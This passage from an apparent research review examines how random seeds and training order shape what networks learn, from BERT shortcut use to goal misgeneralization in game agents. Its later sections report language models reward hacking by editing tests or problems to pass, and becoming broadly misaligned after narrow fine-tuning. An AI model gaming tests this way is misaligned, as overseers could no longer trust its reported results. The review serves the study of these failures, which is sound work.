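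These results are only limited evidence that the route doesn't affect the features. Manning-Coe and colleagues deliberately chose Ising examples that favoured energy over the main alternative, the overall balance of up and down cells, so the networks had little opportunity to learn competing features. In the addition task, they checked whether each neuron was tuned to one frequency, but not whether different networks used the same frequencies, so they would have missed this kind of difference in features.

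### Which final properties depend on order

The experiments show that early training can change a network's final accuracy, how strongly it represents a feature, and, in a small arithmetic task, which of several equally good features it uses. They don't show that every change of order matters, since BERT recovered its average quality after a short delay in syntactic attention, and image classifiers recovered from early training on upside-down pictures. The curriculum effects in Pythia were also much weaker in the 410-million-weight model than in the smallest ones.

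None of these experiments establishes that order determines a network's learned objective. To test that, researchers would have to train two groups of networks that differ only in which of two competing features they learn first, continue training until both groups do equally well on the training data, and then test them on inputs where the two features would lead to different actions. The simple classifier above shows that the outcome could depend on order, but also that a common setting such as weight decay could remove the difference.

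## Same training score, different behaviour on new inputs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can score almost identically on familiar test data and still respond very differently to unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have shown this repeatedly, but most of them tested only finished models, so they found out how far the runs had diverged but not whether the runs had learned features in the same order.

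### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known case is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On 9,815 test examples of the same kind as the training data, the runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer about 93% of the time.

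The researchers then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that ignore grammar. The table covers five kinds of pair in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. A model that guessed at random would score 50%.

| Kind of pair | Example | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse thanked the cook. / The cook thanked the nurse. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
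| Prepositional phrase | The nurse near the pilot thanked the cooks. / The cooks thanked the pilot. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The nurse thanked the cook who the pilot paid. / The cook thanked the pilot. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The nurse thanked the cook and the pilot. / The cook thanked the pilot. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The nurse was thanked by the cook. / The nurse thanked the cook. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

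The weaker runs relied on a shortcut called lexical overlap, which is to answer that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all of its words appear in the first. This usually gives the right answer on the training data, so relying on it barely lowers a run's score there. A run that always used it would score 0% on all five kinds of pair. Even the best run got a third of the swapped pairs wrong, so none had fully replaced the shortcut with grammar, and the runs differed in how heavily they relied on it.

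The limited number of test examples can't explain the spread between runs. HANS has 1,000 pairs of each kind, so a run with the average score of 19% would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, while the standard deviation between runs on swapped pairs was 17 points. In Jordan's image classifiers, by contrast, most of the variation between runs on the familiar test was noise from the limited number of test examples.

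All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT, so their learning order was identical up to the start of fine-tuning. Three passes through the fine-tuning data were still enough to make them behave differently on new inputs. McCoy and colleagues did not measure the order in which the runs learned features during fine-tuning.

### Stopping early or ending elsewhere

Perhaps every run learns the shortcut first, and only some go on to learn the grammar. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found a similar sequence inside individual BERT models. Accuracy on familiar examples levelled off early, and accuracy on HANS began to rise much later. When they pruned a finished model in many different ways, nine attention heads survived every time. Four of them mainly linked words that appeared in both sentences, as the shortcut requires.

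The same nine heads were already in place just before accuracy on HANS began to rise. Disabling heads from this group in the finished model made it much worse on HANS, so the components that handle grammar seem to build on the shortcut. But the seeds in this experiment changed only the pruning, not the training, so Bhaskar and colleagues give a reason to expect a common order across runs but did not test for one.

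Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that stopping too early, which more training should fix, does not explain all of the weaker runs. They looked for loss barriers between each pair of the 100 models of McCoy and colleagues, much as Altıntaş and colleagues later did for image classifiers. Their measure, the convexity gap, is the highest barrier between any two points on the straight line joining two models' weights.

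The models fell into two groups, with low barriers inside each group and higher ones between them:

| Group | Models | Familiar test | HANS pairs that defeat the overlap shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| Smaller | 12 | 83.9% | 9.6% |

The smaller group did tend to do better on some pairs, such as "If the nurse slept, the cook left" and "The nurse slept". A model can make the usual mistake on such a pair only if it recognises "the nurse slept" as a complete clause. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group uses shortcuts that depend on sentence structure, while the smaller group treats a sentence as an unordered set of words.

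To see whether runs change groups, they fine-tuned another 100 copies of BERT to recognise questions with the same meaning, and compared them at three points in training. Models near the boundary sometimes moved from the smaller group into the larger one, but models well inside the smaller group moved further from the larger one as training continued. This is evidence that some runs reach a different solution, rather than stopping before they reach the same one. However, the groups differed more clearly on the familiar test than on the unfamiliar one, so this task is a less clear example of models with matching scores behaving differently on new inputs.

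The split also depends on the model and the training procedure. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining, did better on HANS and showed no clear groups. Training only BERT's new classifier before fine-tuning the whole network also largely removed the groups. Where groups do exist, a curved path with almost constant loss connects them, so they are separate only along straight lines.

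Juneja and colleagues' snapshots show roughly when runs become committed to a group, but nobody measured which features each run had learned by then. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, located the difference within the finished networks. They took the ten best and ten worst models on the overlap pairs and joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. Joins in the first three quarters of the network lowered accuracy very little. With later joins, combining a good model with a bad one lowered accuracy considerably, while combining two good models or two bad ones still had almost no effect.

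The runs therefore have interchangeable features in their lower layers and different ones near the top. Some of the similarity in the lower layers may come from the pretrained BERT that all the runs started from. The result also doesn't establish the order in which features were learned, because a network's lower layers don't necessarily finish learning first.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. Scores on that data can't distinguish between these models, so arbitrary details such as the random seed may determine which one a developer gets.

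They separate this from a second kind of failure, in which using the wrong feature improves the training score. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. A classifier that uses the ink will score better on the training photographs than one that ignores it, so every run should learn to use it. When runs fail to different degrees, the training data probably don't determine which feature a network learns.

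Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence about the training data than disagreement is. All 100 copies of BERT failed on passive sentences, but that doesn't prove that the training data rewarded the failure. The data might have allowed a better solution that training from these starting weights never reached. Changing the seed only samples the solutions that training tends to find, so D'Amour and colleagues treat variation between seeds as a conservative measure of underspecification.

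Researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They tested the classifiers on ordinary photographs, altered photographs, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
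| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

Pixelating the images increased the variation between seeds about twentyfold. Accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted which runs would perform best on the altered ones. In a much larger network with an accuracy of 86.2%, accuracy on images with altered contrast still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across runs that shared their pretraining.

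D'Amour and colleagues did not track the learning order of these 50 classifiers. Hacohen and colleagues trained the same design on the same dataset to about the same accuracy, and found that groups of runs learned the images in nearly the same order. The 50 classifiers therefore probably also learned the images in a similar order, even though they differed on pixelated pictures. This evidence is indirect because it combines two sets of networks, and it concerns the order in which networks learn examples, not features.

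### Two rules that fit the same sentences

Researchers can make the choice between solutions explicit by designing a task with exactly two. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model can move the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does") to the front, or it can follow English grammar and move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules move the same "does" here, and they give the same result for every question in the training data.

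The two rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The grammatical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary, produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On such sentences, a model that always follows the grammatical rule scores 100% and one that always follows the simpler rule scores 0%.

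The models also practised copying statements, and the kind of statement they copied influenced which rule they learned. In all 50 runs where none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, the models failed to learn the grammatical rule, but they learned it in most runs where every copied statement had one. With certain mixtures, some runs settled at a score of 100%, others settled at 0%, and others swung between high and low scores for much of training.

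Training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences were nevertheless consistent across seeds throughout training. This comes close to showing that the runs followed the same course to different results, but it doesn't show that they learned features in the same order. Both rules give the same answers to the training questions, so a run could learn either one first without any visible effect on its accuracy there. Qin and colleagues tested the models every 2,000 steps on sentences where the rules give different answers. These tests show which rule a run was using at the time, but not whether it had also learned the other. For a run that keeps switching, it isn't clear what "first" would mean.

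Internal activity might help predict how a network will behave on new inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* describes hundreds of small transformers that reached perfect accuracy on familiar data but followed different rules on new data. Their attention patterns on familiar inputs were enough to predict which rule each one would follow. But when the researchers disabled the components behind a pattern, they found that some patterns worked against the rule they predicted. Researchers might be able to use such a pattern to detect when two runs begin to differ, even if it doesn't cause the difference.

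### How two peaks can turn a smooth trend into a jump

When runs split into two groups, their average describes a typical run poorly. This matters for claims about emergence, where a language model's ability seems to appear suddenly at a particular size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* attributes many of these jumps to how results are distributed across random seeds.

Its main experiments test length generalization, the ability to apply a learned procedure to inputs longer than those seen in training. The researchers trained one set of models on addition up to length 35 and tested them on sums of length 40. They trained another set on counting up to length 30 and tested them at length 60. There were 200 models of each size for addition and 250 for counting. The smallest models all failed at the longer sums. The scores formed two peaks, one for good runs and one for bad runs, only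 at larger sizes.

If a share p of the runs succeeds, the average score is

average = p × (score of successful runs) + (1 − p) × (score of failed runs)

Suppose successful runs score 95% and failed runs score 5%, and that larger models succeed more often. These figures are invented:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
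| 2 | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 41% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| 5 | 80% | 77% | 95% |

The average score rises steadily, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 95% between sizes 3 and 4. Developers usually train only one model of each size, so they would see 5% or 95% each time and might find the jump at almost any size. In the addition experiments, too, the average and the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly while the most common score jumped.

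Models with a single layer never solved the longer sums, even though they were perfect at familiar lengths. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, though success was not yet the usual result. The two peaks remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so they are not just a consequence of marking each sum right or wrong.

They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. They reset its last attention layer and output layer using 80 random seeds, then trained it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions in the mixture, most runs scored close to zero. With 10%, some runs still scored close to zero, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. With more than 20%, every run scored about 25% or more. The split mostly reflected whether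 a model had learned to answer in the required format, so it doesn't show that the seed decides how much a model knows.

None of these experiments measured the order in which each run learned features, so they don't show whether successful and failed runs had learned the same things beforehand.

### The pretraining lottery

The copies of BERT in the first experiment all shared one pretraining run. D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained BERT five times, then fine-tuned each version 20 times. Some of the resulting models associated occupations with gender much more strongly than others did, despite similar accuracy on the main task. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other on a test of which person a pronoun refers to. The pretraining seed can therefore cause differences that fine-tuning doesn't remove.

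Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied this effect in 278 pretraining runs of a small transformer. The training text contains statements from seven geometric tasks about 5,175 cities, which are identified only by code names. For example, "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728" gives the distance between two cities. The model never sees the cities' coordinates, so it has to form some internal map from the relations between them.

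Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In every fine-tuning example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were in the rest of the world. The test mixed cities from the two regions and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees. A model with a single consistent map of the world should be able to transfer what it has learned to these mixed examples.

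The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park treat anything up to 0.205 as a failure to generalize, because models without a joint map can score almost that high. By this standard, 216 of the 278 runs failed. Most of them still did well on angles within one region, where the median accuracy was 0.89.

Runs with lower pretraining loss did somewhat better on average (a correlation of −0.41), but choosing by loss would rarely find a good run. Only two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 best at generalizing. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 runs from the checkpoint at which each first reached a shared loss value. Accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and it correlated at 0.84 with the results from the final checkpoints, so the ranking of the runs was largely settled by that point.

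### Whether the 278 runs shared an order

This experiment comes closest to checking a learning order against a later result. Yang and Park tested all seven pretraining tasks at 42 checkpoints, and the scores did not separate the runs that would later generalize from those that would not at any checkpoint. In a sample of 47 runs, the loss during the first 5,000 steps didn't separate them either. Yet pictures of the models' internal maps looked markedly different between runs early in pretraining, and the differences lasted.

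Yang and Park did not report the order in which each run learned the seven tasks, or how well those orders agreed, so their results don't show that the runs learned the same skills in the same order using different features. Different runs could have learned the tasks in different orders, as long as the order was unrelated to later generalization. The evidence about the maps is visual, and simple numerical summaries of them hardly predicted which runs would generalize, so it remains unclear what makes a map good.

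### Fine-tuning seeds, starting weights and data order

Fine-tuning seeds mattered much less than pretraining seeds. Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretraining runs ten times each. The pretraining seed accounted for about 74% of the variance in generalization. Runs close to the 0.205 threshold were the most sensitive to the fine-tuning seed, and one ranged from 0.09 to 0.31.

McCoy and colleagues, by contrast, got very large differences from changing only the fine-tuning seed. This may be because the pretrained BERT already had features for both the shortcut and some grammar, so fine-tuning could use either. Most of Yang and Park's models seem to have lacked a usable joint map, and changing the fine-tuning seed could not create one.

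To separate the effects of starting weights and data order, Yang and Park took ten pretraining runs and trained a new model for each of the 90 other combinations of their starting weights and data orders. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12), or how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02). The best new combination scored 0.36, although the two runs it combined had scored 0.30 and 0.25.

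Fourteen of the 90 combinations passed the 0.205 threshold, not far from the 20 or so expected if each were a fresh draw from the original 278 runs. So some combinations may just happen to work, without their starting weights or data order being good in themselves. Yang and Park trained each combination once, so they can't tell how much of the pattern is a repeatable interaction between the two.

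### Copying a representation from one run to another

Yang and Park next tested whether the internal map causes the difference. In a separate version of the experiment, they added each city's true coordinates to the model's internal activity during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Coordinates shuffled between cities gave no improvement, so the model benefited from the correct geometry, not just from having a label for each city.

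They then copied the learned representation of a good run (the teacher) into a poor one (the recipient). This added a penalty to the recipient's loss:

penalty = ‖recipient's layer-5 activity − teacher's layer-5 activity‖²

The recipient first trained on ordinary pretraining text with this penalty, then on the angle task with the penalty still on. In two runs that had scored poorly, accuracy rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. When Yang and Park instead trained the recipients to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities, accuracy stayed at about 0.07, although the models' outputs became more alike. Two runs can therefore produce very similar outputs on familiar text and still differ in what they can learn next.

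The improvement depended on the teacher. Across 274 teachers, it correlated at 0.70 with how well the teacher generalized when a penalty limited changes to its representation during fine-tuning. But in a smaller comparison with 29 teachers, it did not track the teacher's score after ordinary fine-tuning, the score that ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park attribute this to ordinary fine-tuning also altering the representation, which makes its results a less direct measure of what pretraining produced.

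In one control, they pretrained models on text that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, and supplied those relations only afterwards. None of 25 fine-tuning runs from these models passed the threshold. As with the image classifiers that saw blurred pictures for too long, the missing information seems to have arrived too late. But the models also saw less of that information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

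### The Pythia test

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment on ten seeds of each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million weights. The models learned invented facts about which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. They were also trained to name the country where each of 240 people lives, and were tested on 160 other people, which required combining two facts they had learned separately.

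| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning, range over ten seeds | Weak seed before copying | Weak seed after copying from deep layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 to 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.30 to 0.54 | 0.28 and 0.37 | 0.47 to 0.56 and 0.48 to 0.55 |

The "before" and "after" figures are averages over several fine-tuning seeds, which is why one of them falls slightly outside the range from single runs. The control, holding a weak model close to its own original representation, sometimes helped too, but copying from a strong seed usually helped much more. Copying from shallower layers gave little or no improvement over the control.

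These results support the idea that deep representations affect generalization in language models. They are weaker evidence that the seeds differed much to begin with. If the test has one question for each of the 160 people, a score of 0.26 has a standard error of about 0.035. The scores of ten equally good models would then typically span about 0.11, which is the whole range for Pythia-160M. The range for Pythia-410M is about twice what noise would produce, but it includes the two outliers van der Wal and colleagues identified, which may account for some of its width.

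Van der Wal and colleagues' probe results hardly varied in timing between seeds. Together with the Pythia runs, they suggest that models can learn features at roughly the same times and still generalize differently after fine-tuning. But the probes covered seven broad properties, which reveal little about the features that help a model combine two facts, and nobody has compared when those features form in different runs.

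### What a direct test would need

To show that models can learn things in the same order and still behave differently on new inputs, researchers would have to measure both in the same runs. They could start with a task like question formation, where two rules fit all the training data. They would train perhaps 50 models that differ only in their random seeds, save frequent checkpoints, and continue until the training scores match. Before sorting the runs by final behaviour, they would also need to decide how to determine when a model has learned each example, skill and feature.

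Researchers could then compare learning orders within pairs of runs that ended with the same rule and within pairs that ended with different rules. If the average rank correlation were 0.9 for both kinds of pair, the overall order would not explain why some runs ended with different rules. If it were 0.9 for same-rule pairs and 0.6 for different-rule pairs, the order would help predict which rule a run ended with.

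Researchers would need to check separately which of the two competing rules a network learns first, since swapping them would barely change a long ranking of features by when they were learned. Accuracy on training examples can't show when the network learned each rule, so researchers would have to test it on sentences where the rules give different answers. They would also need an internal marker that shows when a rule is present but doesn't yet determine the output.

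Suppose all 50 runs learned the simple rule first, then 30 kept it and 20 switched to grammar. Something other than which rule came first must then have caused the split. If each run instead kept whichever rule it learned first, the order of the two rules would explain the whole split. Even if all 50 runs learned the simple rule first, the true share of runs that learn grammar first could be as high as about 7%.

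Yang and Park already have scores on seven tasks at 42 checkpoints for 278 runs. They could use these to work out the order in which the network learned skills in each run, then check whether runs with similar orders generalize similarly. Working out when the internal maps form would be harder, because researchers would first have to find out which property of a map makes it useful.

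## Learned objectives in repeated training runs

Models trained with only the random seed changed can behave differently on new inputs, but this doesn't by itself mean that they pursue different goals. The clearest evidence that the seed can change a model's goal comes from agents in simple video games. Studies of language models mostly show that the seed changes how often a model misbehaves, and nearly all of these studies start every run from the same pretrained model.

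### Inferring an objective from behaviour

Researchers can't yet identify a network's goal from its weights, so they observe what the system does when two goals that coincided in training require different behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, alongside a partner that knew the order. During training, following the partner and visiting the spheres correctly earned the same reward. When the researchers substituted a partner that always used a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it lost points and could observe the loss. Its behaviour therefore fits the goal of following the partner.

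In another test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This was a loss of ability, so it is not evidence about the agent's goal.

Behaviour can also fall between two goals. In a second game, agents collected apples and picked up shields to protect themselves from monsters. One agent trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer tests it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, so it collected fewer apples, though it still collected some.

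*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* offers a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how probable a path through a grid would be for an agent heading towards some square and for a simple device that only reacts to the next cell. The agent was about 8 million times as probable an explanation as the device for a path to the goal's former location, but the device better explained a path that mostly wandered at random. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

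### The coin at the end of the level

The same paper reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in 2021. One used CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

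The researchers then trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They measured how often each agent died or got stuck, and how often it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. The second kind of failure became rarer as the share increased, and random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced it.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some by accident. The researchers estimated how often this happens by measuring how many coins an agent would hit if it couldn't see them. Even agents that had never trained with a randomly placed coin hit the coin slightly more often than this baseline, so they may not have ignored it completely.

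The researchers report that the behaviour was consistent across "multiple random seeds", but they don't say how many agents they trained from different seeds. The number matters because even if ten runs all ignored the coin, the true share of runs that pursue it could be as high as about 31%.

Even a single run may produce an agent with more than one objective. These agents have two parts: an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

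*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that goal misgeneralization recurs in grid worlds when training levels are chosen at random. Choosing levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score made the problem less common.

### Colour against shape

In another of the 2021 experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests, which suggested it was pursuing colour rather than shape.

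In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in this experiment. Shrinking the images for the agent made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained more than 1,000 agents, usually 100 for each version of the task. Within each version, they changed only the seed, which set both the starting weights and the training mazes.

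Each agent was tested in 1,000 new mazes. A competent agent reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random moves. It stepped on an object it wasn't seeking about 20% of the time, so choosing an object 80% of the time counted as a full preference.

Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, although several equally capable agents had no preference. Preferences varied much more when the line was green, with many agents choosing the line and others the gem.

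The likely reason is that the agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
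| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to prefer colour. If the line is green, the agent can see both objects and may choose the line, so it seems to prefer shape. An agent that uses only the red channel would do the opposite in each test.

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents a red line and a green line on a black background, roughly half preferred each, and many had only a weak preference. The preference between these lines explained 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the colour channel an agent favours accounts for much, but not all, of the difference between seeds. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape too.

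Another result doesn't fit the explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. They then had the agents choose between a yellow line and a red gem. Only about half chose the yellow line, even though it looks just like the training goal in the red channel. The researchers couldn't explain why.

It's debatable whether agents that use different channels have different objectives. An agent that can't see a red line would ignore it whatever its objective. But two equally capable agents trained on the same task still go to different objects, which is what would worry a developer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the agents after training, so their results don't show whether the agents learned to use the channels in different orders.

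### One agent in 512

The largest experiment trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but strongly preferred purple lines.

The researchers searched a large set of results for oddities, so they were likely to find some. But they measured each preference on 1,000 mazes, so the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, which is too small to explain a strong preference.

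A study with ten seeds has about a 2% chance of including a type of agent that occurs once in 512 runs. A 95% chance would take about 1,500 runs. Studies with a handful of seeds can therefore estimate the typical spread, but they can't show that rare objectives don't occur.

### Strength of preference and direction of preference

A seed can change how strongly a system prefers one thing to another, or it can reverse the preference. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use a model of preferences that makes the difference clear. It gives each object a score, and the probability that an agent chooses A over B is

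P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 0 in one run, so the agent chooses A 88% of the time. In a second run, the scores are 1 and 0, and the agent chooses A 73% of the time. Both agents prefer A, but the second prefers it less strongly. In a third run, the scores are 0 and 1, so the agent chooses A 27% of the time and its preference is reversed. The split between red and green lines is a reversal of this kind.

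Brown and Young trained 298 maze agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They used some of the pairs to fit a score for each object. Among the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, these scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, although nothing in training required this.

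Agents trained on one goal and then on another continued to value features of the first goal, even if the second didn't share them. If the two goals did share a feature, such as a colour, the agents learned to value the second goal's other feature less, as gradient starvation would predict. Reversing the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Across all the agents, though, a model that left out the order of the stages predicted preferences almost as well as one that included it.

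Brown and Young deliberately changed the order of the stages, but they trained each agent from a single seed, so they couldn't measure how much preferences vary when the order stays the same. Shape influenced these agents more than colour did, the reverse of the 2021 result, so neither preference is a general rule.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often language models cheated and, separately, how they did it. The models could pass a test of number puzzles by editing files instead of solving the puzzles. A model with 3 billion weights cheated up to about 60% of the time, by changing the problem. One with 7 billion weights cheated up to about 96% of the time, always by changing the test. The models differed in size and training, so the results don't isolate the effect of the random seed. Different ways of cheating may also serve the same goal of passing.

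This kind of research often lacks repeated runs. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which studies a method of preventing reward hacking, relied mainly on single-seed pilot runs and listed the lack of averages over several seeds as an important gap.

### Narrow training that causes broad misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. They asked the models to complete 240 sentences about subjects such as deception, violence and power, and had another model score the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. To isolate the effect of the insecure code, they compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code.

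Seven of the models showed no significant effect on either seed. The table gives the drop in alignment score for the other five.

| Model | First seed | Second seed | Significant on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second only |

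The average for Llama-3.1-70B is about 1.5, but the effect in one run was twice that in the other. A result that is significant on one seed and not on the other doesn't prove that the seeds differ, since both drops could come from the same underlying effect plus noise. The scores also average over eight kinds of misalignment, so they measure how misaligned the model was after a run, not which objective it learned. Two runs could get the same score even if one produced a more deceptive model and the other a more violent one.

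Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints, which makes this one of the few studies that can compare the order of two changes across seeds. In every run with a significant drop in alignment, the model had learned at least 75% of the coding task before the drop appeared. But the order was less consistent for truthfulness, which they measured with a separate set of questions:

| Model | Seed | Coding task learned when truthfulness began to fall |
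|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | First | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Second | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | First | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Second | 93% |

With one seed, each model learned the task and then became less truthful, but with the other it became less truthful before learning much of the task. The timing is based on when the drop in truthfulness first became statistically significant, so noise may explain part of the difference. Even so, the difference is a reason not to assume that changes in a model's values follow a fixed order.

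Other studies found more agreement between runs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o with three seeds on each of several sets of advice, and found broad misalignment after bad advice but not after good advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning-rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice. The researchers looked for runs that were better aligned than others despite an equal or lower training loss, but the differences they found shrank as they added test questions. This suggests the schedules didn't lead to clearly different solutions, although other seeds or datasets might.

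Small changes to the data may matter more. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety by an amount that depends on the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each model on the same data. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, regardless of the seed.

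### Trained opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained political opinions into three language models. They used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and mixed the two parties' answers in 11 proportions. They measured the result with

agreement score = answers matching Democrats / answers matching either party

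A score of 0.5 means a model favours neither party. The training was repeated with three seeds, using supervised fine-tuning on example answers, DPO (which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers) and GRPO (which rewards answers that the model generates itself). The table gives the typical standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
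|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Supervised, DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Supervised, GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

When the training answers favoured one party, all three seeds gave the same overall pattern, and models usually favoured that party more strongly than the data did. At the largest standard deviation, 0.076, the scores from three runs would typically span about 0.13. That makes little difference to a model with a score of 0.9, but a model near 0.5 could lean towards either party depending on the seed.

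When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options in a further test, training on more Democratic answers usually made the models agree with Democrats less. The models seem to have partly learned to prefer the option numbers that had coincided with one party's answers in training. Agreement between seeds may therefore reflect a shared preference for those numbers rather than shared political values.

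Models with the same agreement score could also differ in how easily an instruction changed their answers. Some Llama models stayed neutral through two stages of training, while others first learned to favour Republicans and then became neutral. The researchers told both groups to ignore earlier instructions and choose the answer of the party they agreed with less. On questions where a model had originally given the answer of the party it agreed with more, this changed 58% of answers in the first group but only 7% in the second. An agreement score can therefore miss differences that come from earlier training.

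### Models pretrained more than once

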